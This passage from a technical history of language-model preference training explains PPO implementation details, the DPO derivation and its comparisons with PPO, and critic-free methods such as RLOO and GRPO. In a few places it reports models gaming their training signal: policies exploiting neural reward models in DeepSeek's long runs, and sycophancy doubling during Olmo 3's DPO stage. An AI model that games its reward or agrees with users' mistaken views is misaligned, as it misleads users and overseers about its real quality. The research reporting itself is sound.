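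That suggests each lab's existing code and habits mattered more than any individual's preference. The GopherCite team wrote that they followed the training set-up of an earlier DeepMind project. PPO had been OpenAI's default reinforcement learning algorithm since 2017. Anthropic and Meta both wrote that they were following Stiennon and colleagues' approach, and their settings show its influence.

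| Project | Clipping range ε | Passes over each batch | KL coefficient β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 summaries, 2019 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.03 or 0.1 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 0.2 | 1 to 4 | 0.001 |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.005 or 0.01 |

The KL coefficient varies a hundredfold, partly because reward models use different scales. The clipping range is always 0.2, the value that scored best on seven simulated robot tasks in 2017. Bai and colleagues did search over various settings and chose 0.2, so it may be a good value. The choice may also matter little, since clipping affects so few tokens.

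Public code made it easy for others to choose PPO too. TRL, a library first released in 2020, modelled its PPO training on the GPT-2 project. CarperAI's trlX began as a modified copy of TRL, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat packaged InstructGPT's three stages for people who wanted their own version of ChatGPT. RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI, offered A2C and TRPO as well as PPO. *OpenRLHF* (2024) also supported best-of-N fine-tuning and a supervised method in which a model learns from scored examples and users later ask for the scores they want. Patents were apparently no obstacle either. Schulman said that he had never looked into patenting anything and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI hadn't.

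ChatGPT's fame can't explain the early choices of PPO, because Anthropic's paper came out seven months before ChatGPT and TRL is older still. Fame probably mattered more in 2023, when many developers wanted to reproduce ChatGPT and OpenAI had named PPO as part of its training method. Developers who set out to copy that method had chosen PPO before comparing it with alternatives. This is an inference from the timing, and the Llama 2 team, for example, cited the research literature and didn't give ChatGPT as a reason.

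The best-supported explanations are therefore that the code already existed and the recipe had already worked. These explanations also fit DeepMind's choice, whereas the stability argument does not. A team trying a new optimiser would have had to debug it along with a new reward model and new data.

### Reproducing it outside OpenAI

Copying the recipe was hard, even with public code. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues at Hugging Face and other institutions gave three reasons: small code details can determine whether training is stable, answers to general instructions are hard to evaluate, and each experiment takes a long time. They therefore reproduced the 2020 summarisation project, whose short outputs are quicker to generate and easier to judge.

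They listed 25 details and traced many of them to particular lines of OpenAI's released code. Several concern the token that marks the end of a text. The reward model learns to score a summary only at this token, and its outputs at earlier tokens are meaningless and almost always negative. A summary cut off by the length limit has no end token and so no valid score. Every such summary is therefore given a fixed reward of −1, which also trains the policy to finish within the limit.

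A related failure occurs when programs use the end token to pad short texts to a standard length, which is a common shortcut. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to produce the end token and keeps writing past the end of its summary.

Another detail is switching off dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of the network, so the same policy gives a token a different probability each time the program computes it. The probability ratio would then differ from 1 before any training, and the KL estimate would become unreliable.

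Published descriptions were sometimes incomplete or inconsistent with the code. The formula for the reward model's initial weights in Stiennon and colleagues' paper differs from the one in their code. The Hugging Face team also had to guess at some details, such as how OpenAI reused its 116,722 training posts over a million episodes.

The team trained models of three sizes from the openly available Pythia family, with four random seeds for each and the same learning rate throughout. GPT-3.5 compared the resulting summaries with those written by Reddit users. The reward models improved with size:

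| Reward model | Agreement with people's choices | Agreement with GPT-3.5's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 62.8% | About 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The policies improved too. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won almost 80 percent of the summary comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, and both larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. The PPO policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, but they also won when the team compared summaries of similar length.

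At the smallest size, two of the four runs collapsed. Their policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. One policy wrote sentences with no spaces, beginning "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". PPO was still doing its own task, since these runs earned more total reward than the others. With β at 0.05, a divergence of 85 nats takes about 4.3 points off the reward, but the reward model's errors were large enough to offset that penalty. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, so it was a poor guide for any optimiser.

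Some details mattered less than they first seemed to. For example, rescaling the rewards to a standard spread lowered the policies' win rate, but it also made their summaries shorter. Among summaries of similar length, the policies did about equally well with or without rescaling.

PPO also needed a lot of hardware. The team used machines with eight H100 graphics processors, among the most powerful then on sale, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter runs it still had to move the reference and reward models into the computer's ordinary memory.

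## 2023–2026: DPO and training on preferences without reinforcement learning

RLHF with PPO needs a reward model, a critic and a steady supply of new samples to find a policy that scores well without drifting far from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a known formula for the best such policy to replace this procedure with supervised training on pairs of responses. The method, DPO, works without a separate reward model, a critic or sampling during training, which is much of what nostalgebraist had wanted in 2020.

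### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation begins with the usual RLHF objective. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β D_KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where the average is over responses y that π itself writes. The KL divergence is an average over the same responses, so the two terms combine:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise. Writing r/β as log e^(r/β) then puts everything inside one logarithm:

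E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the bottom of the fraction were a probability distribution, but it doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), fixes that:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now

D_KL( π ‖ π\* ) − log Z(x).

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is π\*, the one that makes the KL divergence zero. The objective in the 2016 melody experiments had the same solution.

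Nobody can compute π\* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is unknown, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, the probability of that preference is

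σ( β log( π\*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π\*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

The last step is to put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π\* and make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

The DPO loss is the loss used to train the reward model in ordinary RLHF, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. That quantity is called the implicit reward.

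The program calculates the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model, computes the loss, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the policy. It uses only two networks, whereas OpenAI's summarisation project needed four.

### One preference pair

Suppose β is 0.1, and the two responses in a pair have these log-probabilities:

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
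| Under the reference model | −40 | −35 |
| Under the policy, after some training | −38 | −39 |
| Log-ratio | 2 | −4 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is one half, and the loss is 0.69. The reference model assigns the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the preferred one, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on how the policy's probabilities change relative to the reference model's. After some training, the preferred response's implicit reward is 0.6 higher than the rejected one's, so the predicted probability rises to σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.44.

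Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss for this pair is

−β σ( r̂_l − r̂_w ) [ ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x) ].

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) scales the gradient. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.35 after the training in the table. If the policy ranked the pair wrongly by 0.6, the factor would be 0.65. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that raises one log-probability and lowers the other without this weighting. When trained this way to summarize Reddit posts, the model broke down and answered some posts with the word "when" repeated until the end of the output.

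A small β allows large changes. To predict the recorded choice with 90 percent probability, the implicit rewards must differ by log 9 ≈ 2.2. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios must then differ by 22, which means the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If each response is 200 tokens long, a change of about 6 percent in the probability of each token is enough to produce this.

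### When DPO and RLHF are equivalent

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy, but only under certain conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward. (Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version for rankings of several responses.)
- The reference model gives every response a probability above zero, and β is positive.
- The policy can represent π\*, and training actually finds it.
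- There are enough comparisons to determine the reward differences between all responses, including ones that nobody has compared.

Expressing the reward through the policy doesn't rule out any preferences. Rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and not on the response, lead to the same choices and the same best policy. Among these rewards, the implicit reward is the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

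Rafailov and colleagues also connected Z(x) to PPO's instability. The term β log Z(x) acts as a baseline for the prompt, and without a good one the policy gradient is noisy. RLHF has to approximate this baseline by training a critic or shifting the rewards, but in DPO it cancels exactly.

The last condition never holds in practice. With limited data, both methods have to extrapolate to responses that nobody compared. In RLHF, the reward model scores responses generated by the policy, and the KL penalty applies to those same responses. DPO trains without sampling responses from the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model in the loss. The loss therefore measures drift from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset.

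### The first experiments against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The first was a controlled test in which GPT-2 large continued movie reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores determined which was preferred in each of the six possible pairs. Across 22 training runs of several methods with different settings, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's exact score. That version had better information than DPO, so its lower reward must have come from failing to find the best policy for its own objective. PPO had also fallen short of the best possible reward in OpenAI's 2019 test. The PPO baseline was reasonable, since the team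 tuned its settings and normalised the rewards.

The second task was OpenAI's Reddit summarisation, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and the comparisons from 2020. GPT-4 judged each summary against the one the Reddit user had written. At a sampling temperature of 0, DPO won about 61 percent of the time and PPO 57 percent. PPO's summaries got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's declined less. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36 percent of the time and PPO 26 percent.

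These summarisation gains are modest, and a stronger PPO run might have erased them. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues later reached a much higher win rate on the same task with PPO, though with a different judge and base model. DPO might also have done better, since its team had barely tuned β.

The third comparison, on Anthropic's dialogue data, provides little evidence about PPO. The DPO paper tested a public PPO model trained on the same data but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat a pretrained 2.8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. The paper instead used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

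The original experiments showed convincingly that DPO worked and was much easier to run, but they were weaker evidence that it beat a well-tuned PPO.

### Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Llama 3

Open-model developers took up DPO within months. The first prominent example was Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Hugging Face. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) wanted to train it without human labels. They fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. The preferences for DPO came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four model responses rated by GPT-4. They used the highest-rated response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

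The team chose DPO because it could learn from this fixed dataset without sampling new answers from the model during training. Their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which had ten times as many parameters and had been trained with PPO on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. But GPT-4 had also rated the training data, so the test favoured the kind of answer Zephyr had learned to give. Zephyr was still much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding, and the team didn't address safety.

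A month later, the Allen Institute for AI applied the same settings to models of up to 70 billion parameters. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) said they chose DPO because it was simple to implement. They were surprised that settings from a 7-billion-parameter model worked at ten times the size. The largest run took about seven days on a 512-core TPU system.

| Model | AlpacaEval, before and after DPO | TydiQA, before and after DPO |
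|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2, 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| Tulu 2, 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages. The paper's summary says that DPO improved open-ended writing without degrading the models' abilities, but the drop in TydiQA scores contradicts this. The 70-billion-parameter model's average over seven tests also fell, from 73.8 to 72.1.

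Meta's decision mattered more because its Llama 2 team had called PPO the standard. For Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, Meta tried PPO again but chose DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The paper gives no figures with this claim, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or how well Meta had tuned PPO.

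Llama 3's use of DPO was also more complicated than Zephyr's. Meta trained the model in six rounds. In each, people compared new responses from the latest models, and Meta ran DPO mostly on these recent comparisons. Labellers rated how strongly they preferred one response, and Meta kept only the pairs with a clear preference. Labellers could also edit the better response, so some prompts had three ranked responses. Meta still trained a reward model and used it to select the best of 10 to 30 samples per prompt as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

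DPO did save computation. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a later study from the Allen Institute, reports that DPO took 9 hours to train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 pairs, while PPO took three days, plus 10 hours to train the reward model first. Generating responses took up more than 95 percent of PPO's time.

### Comparisons that favoured PPO

In April 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that earlier comparisons had used poor versions of PPO. Their own first version supports this. On APPS, a set of programming problems, they started from a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model that solved 38.6 percent of the introductory problems after supervised fine-tuning. (A problem counts as solved if any of five attempts passes its tests.) They then improved PPO one change at a time:

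| Training | Introductory problems solved | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Plus normalised advantages | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Plus larger batches | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Plus a slowly updated reference model | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Someone who stopped at the second row would have concluded that PPO ruins the model. The last change lets the reference model gradually follow the policy, so the KL penalty holds the policy less closely to its starting point.

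With all these changes, PPO beat DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, though not by much. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42 percent of the time and DPO's 30 percent, and called the rest ties. The gap was far larger on code. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, a model may write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. The supervised model solved 15.2 percent of the test problems, PPO raised this to 22.4 percent, and DPO lowered it to zero. The DPO model had started writing meaningless code fragments.

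The code results are weak evidence about learning from human preferences, however. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, so it had no reward model to exploit. DPO had to learn from pairs of correct and incorrect programs, many of them unlike anything the model would write. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved slightly fewer APPS problems than supervised fine-tuning did.

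*Unpacking DPO and PPO* came out two months later and is a better test of the two methods on ordinary chat models. The team trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 with each method on the same five preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, averaged over the datasets.

| Ability | PPO's lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
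| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

PPO had the higher overall score on all five datasets, and the average difference was statistically significant. The PPO models were also far more likely to work through a problem step by step, which may explain part of their gain in reasoning.

The choice of data mattered much more. Using only DPO, the team compared 14 preference datasets, and the overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The score without any preference training was 56.8, so some datasets made the model worse. The worst was a collection of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, mainly because training on it made the model less safe. The best was a version of UltraFeedback that averaged GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and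 helpfulness. With about 61,000 pairs, it beat two datasets of 500,000 pairs that researchers had collected from websites. Within UltraFeedback, pairs of responses from weak models improved the model about as much as pairs from strong ones, which suggests that correct rankings mattered more than excellent answers.

PPO also needed long training to keep its small lead over DPO. Increasing the number of prompts per batch eightfold cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12, but its overall score dropped from 61.7 to 61.1, about level with DPO on the same data. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 sampling but added only 0.6 points to the PPO policy's overall score.

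PPO also scored higher than DPO with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, averaging 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model, compared with 64.1 for DPO. One sentence in the paper says DPO did better, but the reported scores show the reverse. These results don't necessarily contradict Meta's, because Meta compared the methods on much larger models and refreshed its preference data every round, while the academic comparison gave DPO one fixed dataset.

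### Why fixed pairs cause trouble

Most explanations for DPO's weaknesses begin with the fixed dataset. PPO samples from the current policy, so if the policy develops a flaw, the reward model may penalize it. DPO keeps training on the same pairs, even after the policy no longer produces responses like them.

Xu and colleagues illustrated the danger with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third zero, and the only comparison favours the first over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second response has zero probability, no matter how the policy divides the rest, so the policy could put 90 percent on the third response, which nobody judged. PPO can't do that because the KL penalty for producing a response with zero reference probability is infinite.

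This proof that PPO is safer is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the third response having a reference probability of zero. Rafailov and colleagues had required every reference probability to be above zero, as it is in language models. Once the third response has even a tiny probability, some reward model that fits the one comparison perfectly would lead RLHF to the same bad policy. In practice, the result depends on which of the many possible solutions training finds. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that no comparison covered from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of the responses that the comparisons left out, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

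A mismatch between the dataset and the policy makes this worse. In a safety experiment, Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, then applied DPO to comparisons that came from other models. Only 55.4 percent of the resulting model's responses were safe. When they first fine-tuned the model on the safe responses in the dataset, so that the pairs looked more like its own output, the safe share after DPO rose to 71.8 percent. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8 percent. PPO reached 99.5 percent without any of these steps. Rafailov and colleagues had anticipated the problem and recommended fine-tuning on the preferred responses first when the model that produced the data isn't available.

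Another problem is that the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. In the earlier example, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses went from −40 and −35 to −38 and −39. Had they gone to −42 and −43 instead, the log-ratios would be −2 and −8. The difference would still be 6 and the loss still 0.44, but the preferred response would have become about seven times less likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, the probability that both responses lose must go to other text, which may be better or much worse.

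The Llama 3 team encountered this problem and added a second term to the loss, the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response with a weight of 0.2. This term rises when the preferred response becomes less likely, so it distinguishes the two outcomes that have the same DPO loss.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" (2024) reports that DPO could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. Meta's researchers suspected that the cause was formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so they thought the loss was pushing the tokens' probability up and down at once. Leaving these tokens out of the loss made training more stable.

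The 2024 study of direct methods found that DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, because it fits the policy's implicit reward to the same limited comparisons that a reward model would be trained on.

### Putting sampling back

Collecting new responses is one remedy if the trouble comes from old ones. In iterative DPO, the current model generates several responses to each prompt, people or a reward model rank them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The updated model generates the next batch. Llama 3's six rounds followed this pattern with human labels.

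Xu and colleagues tried it with a reward model as the judge and the latest policy as the new reference model in each round. In the safety experiment, the share of safe responses rose to 86.7 percent after one round and 99.7 percent after two, matching PPO. But the responses stayed much less helpful than PPO's. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a separate reward model that had played no part in training gave these average scores:

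| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

Fresh samples therefore closed about 60 percent of the gap. Even with them, DPO did poorly on code, where the iterative version solved 3.2 percent of the CodeContests problems, still far below the supervised model. On APPS, the base model often failed to write any correct program. The team then used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so those pairs again included text the model wouldn't have written.

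Iterative DPO is less simple than the original because it requires sampling again and usually a reward model. It still needs no critic, and it can generate responses in large batches between rounds instead of before every few gradient steps, as PPO does. Its training data also stay closer to what the policy writes. Fresh comparisons had also helped Anthropic's assistant, which was trained with PPO, so at least part of the benefit comes from the data rather than from either algorithm.

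### Where DPO is used now

By late 2024, some developers were using DPO as a middle stage of training. The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) lists separate checkpoints for each stage, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on checks such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This order gives each method the feedback it handles best, since DPO learns from judgments of style and helpfulness, and reinforcement learning can explore solutions that a program can check.

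The institute trained its OLMo 2 models in the same three stages, and other researchers can closely reproduce the DPO stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retrained OLMo 2 to study what models retain from their training data, matched the original DPO run's settings and its 2,905 steps almost exactly. The logged settings for the reinforcement learning stages were not public, and the learning rates in the institute's experiment names differed from those in its commands.

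Olmo 3, from December 2025, kept DPO as the middle stage of training but used it to make the model more capable, not only to match people's tastes (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Its technique, delta learning, needs no judge because a strong model writes the preferred response and a much weaker one writes the rejected response. The policy learns from the difference between them. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs matched a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. GPT judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more covered longer conversations.

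However, *Olmo 3* notes that most models built for long reasoning skip preference tuning such as DPO, with SmolLM3 as an exception. The evidence for the three-stage order also comes mainly from one institute, which publishes far more about its training than most companies do.

Preference pairs made without a judge can still teach unwanted preferences. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken view, more than doubled during the DPO stage. Training only on the pairs that GPT had judged produced less sycophancy than training only on the strong-versus-weak pairs. The final training stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, did not remove the sycophancy.

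## 2023–2026: Removing the value network, and its partial return

Other developers removed only the critic and kept the sampling that DPO had dropped. By 2025, most open projects that trained models to reason used no critic. In 2026, several research groups found ways to make critics useful again, mainly when training batches are small.

### What the critic costs

PPO for language models keeps up to four networks in memory. The policy and the critic take up most of it because they are trained. A common set-up needs 16 bytes for each trained parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A frozen network needs only 2 bytes per parameter. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the total is 252 GB.

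| Network | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |

Without the critic, the total falls to 140 GB. That fits on two 80 GB graphics processors instead of four, although training also needs memory for generating text and for the intermediate results of each gradient step.

Using a much smaller critic, as InstructGPT did, would also save memory, so the case for dropping the critic depended partly on doubts about how much it helped.

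### REINFORCE with several samples

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that the value network didn't help. A pretrained model's updates already have little noise, so they thought reducing it further wasn't worth the bias the network adds.

To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and varied GAE's λ. The reward was highest at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as they lowered λ to 0.95 (OpenAI's usual value), 0.5 and 0. They then switched off clipping, which had affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and removed the probability ratio too. Neither change hurt performance, and the remaining algorithm was REINFORCE with a critic as its baseline.

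The last step was to replace the critic with something cheaper. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples k responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one:

A_i = R_i − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

The other responses don't depend on response i, so the baseline causes no bias. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to the reference response in the dataset.

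| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with a critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with the average past reward | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The second and third rows give the clearest evidence about the critic. Replacing it with a single running average did not worsen results on any of the three tasks. RLOO improved results further, but it also used more generated text per prompt.

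The PPO row is harder to trust because the PPO-trained Llama model's replies on the dialogue task averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE without a critic and 61 for RLOO with four samples. Replies that short suggest a badly tuned run, like the early PPO versions that Xu and colleagues later improved. Ahmadian and colleagues also didn't study over-optimisation or check GPT-4's judgments against people's.

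ReMax, a 2023 method, replaces the critic with the baseline from IBM's 2016 image captioning work. The baseline is the reward of one extra response, generated by choosing the model's most likely token at each step. RLOO makes fuller use of its samples than ReMax because it learns from every response it generates.

### How GRPO works

The most widely adopted critic-free method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for removing the critic. Training a critic takes extra memory and compute, and it is hard to make the critic accurate at every token when the reward model usually scores only the last one.

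GRPO samples a group of G responses to each question and computes one advantage for each response:

Â_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four responses to a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | Without dividing by the standard deviation | RLOO advantage |
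|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.67 |

Each response's own reward is part of the group mean, which makes the baseline technically biased. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that this does no harm, because the advantages before division by the standard deviation are always (G − 1)/G times RLOO's, or three quarters in this example. If all four responses had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

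GRPO keeps most of the rest of PPO, including the probability ratios and the clipped objective:

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_{i,t} Â_i , clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_i ) − β D_{i,t} ]

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and D_{i,t} is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model. GRPO places this penalty in the loss so that it doesn't complicate the advantages. With q as the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's, the estimate is

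D = q − log q − 1

If the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, q is 0.5 and D is about 0.19. Unlike a plain log-ratio, D is never negative. Its gradient is (1 − q) ∇log π, which on the policy's own samples averages to the gradient of D_KL(π_ref ‖ π). GRPO's penalty therefore differs slightly from the one OpenAI introduced in 2019, which uses the divergence with the two distributions swapped.

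For its main model, DeepSeek sampled 64 solutions per question and took one gradient step on each batch. Because each step used samples from the current policy, every probability ratio was 1 and the clip did nothing. In this run, GRPO was effectively REINFORCE with a group baseline and a KL penalty.

Training with GRPO raised accuracy from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO did better than repeated fine-tuning on correct solutions, but doesn't compare it with PPO. It also reports that training made the model's most common answer across many attempts correct more often, but didn't raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. The model seemed to become more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

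### Why DeepSeek-R1 made GRPO popular

*DeepSeekMath* still used a trained reward model. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced it with rules. One rule checked whether the final answer was correct or the program passed its tests, and another checked whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models here because policies learned to exploit them in long training runs, and retraining them would have taken a lot of resources.

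The experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning. At each training step, it wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The maximum response length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses also grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach.

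Verifiable rewards suit GRPO well. The average of 16 right-or-wrong grades directly estimates the model's chance of solving the question, which is what a critic would have to predict before the first token. Checking an answer also takes far less computation than running a reward model. In the 7-billion-parameter example, dropping both the reward model and the critic reduces memory use to 126 GB, half of PPO's total. After R1, open-source developers largely abandoned critics.

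R1's success was weaker evidence against PPO than this suggests. In the paper's supplement, PPO was well behind GRPO on MATH at λ = 0.95 but nearly caught up at λ = 1. DeepSeek also set GRPO's ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, so clipping applied only to tokens that had become more than 11 times as likely.

GRPO doesn't protect against a bad reward either. In R1's last training stage, DeepSeek also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the policy to exploit them.

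### The biases that Dr. GRPO removes

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training penalizes each token of the longer answer less. Correct answers get more reinforcement per token when they are short. Some of the growth in response length during training may come from this averaging rather than from better reasoning.

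Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. In a group of 16 with 8 correct answers, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. With one correct answer, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the advantages are multiplied by 4.1. The division therefore scales up the advantages for questions the model almost always fails or almost always solves about twice as much as for questions it solves half the time.

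Neither division appears in the gradient of the expected reward, so GRPO optimises something slightly different. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, removes both. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, reports that Dr. GRPO worked well on a 7-billion-parameter model. Most software libraries have also changed the length averaging. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), they now usually sum the loss over all tokens in the group and divide by the total number of tokens, which weights tokens equally regardless of response length.

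### Why critics struggled with long text, and how to repair them

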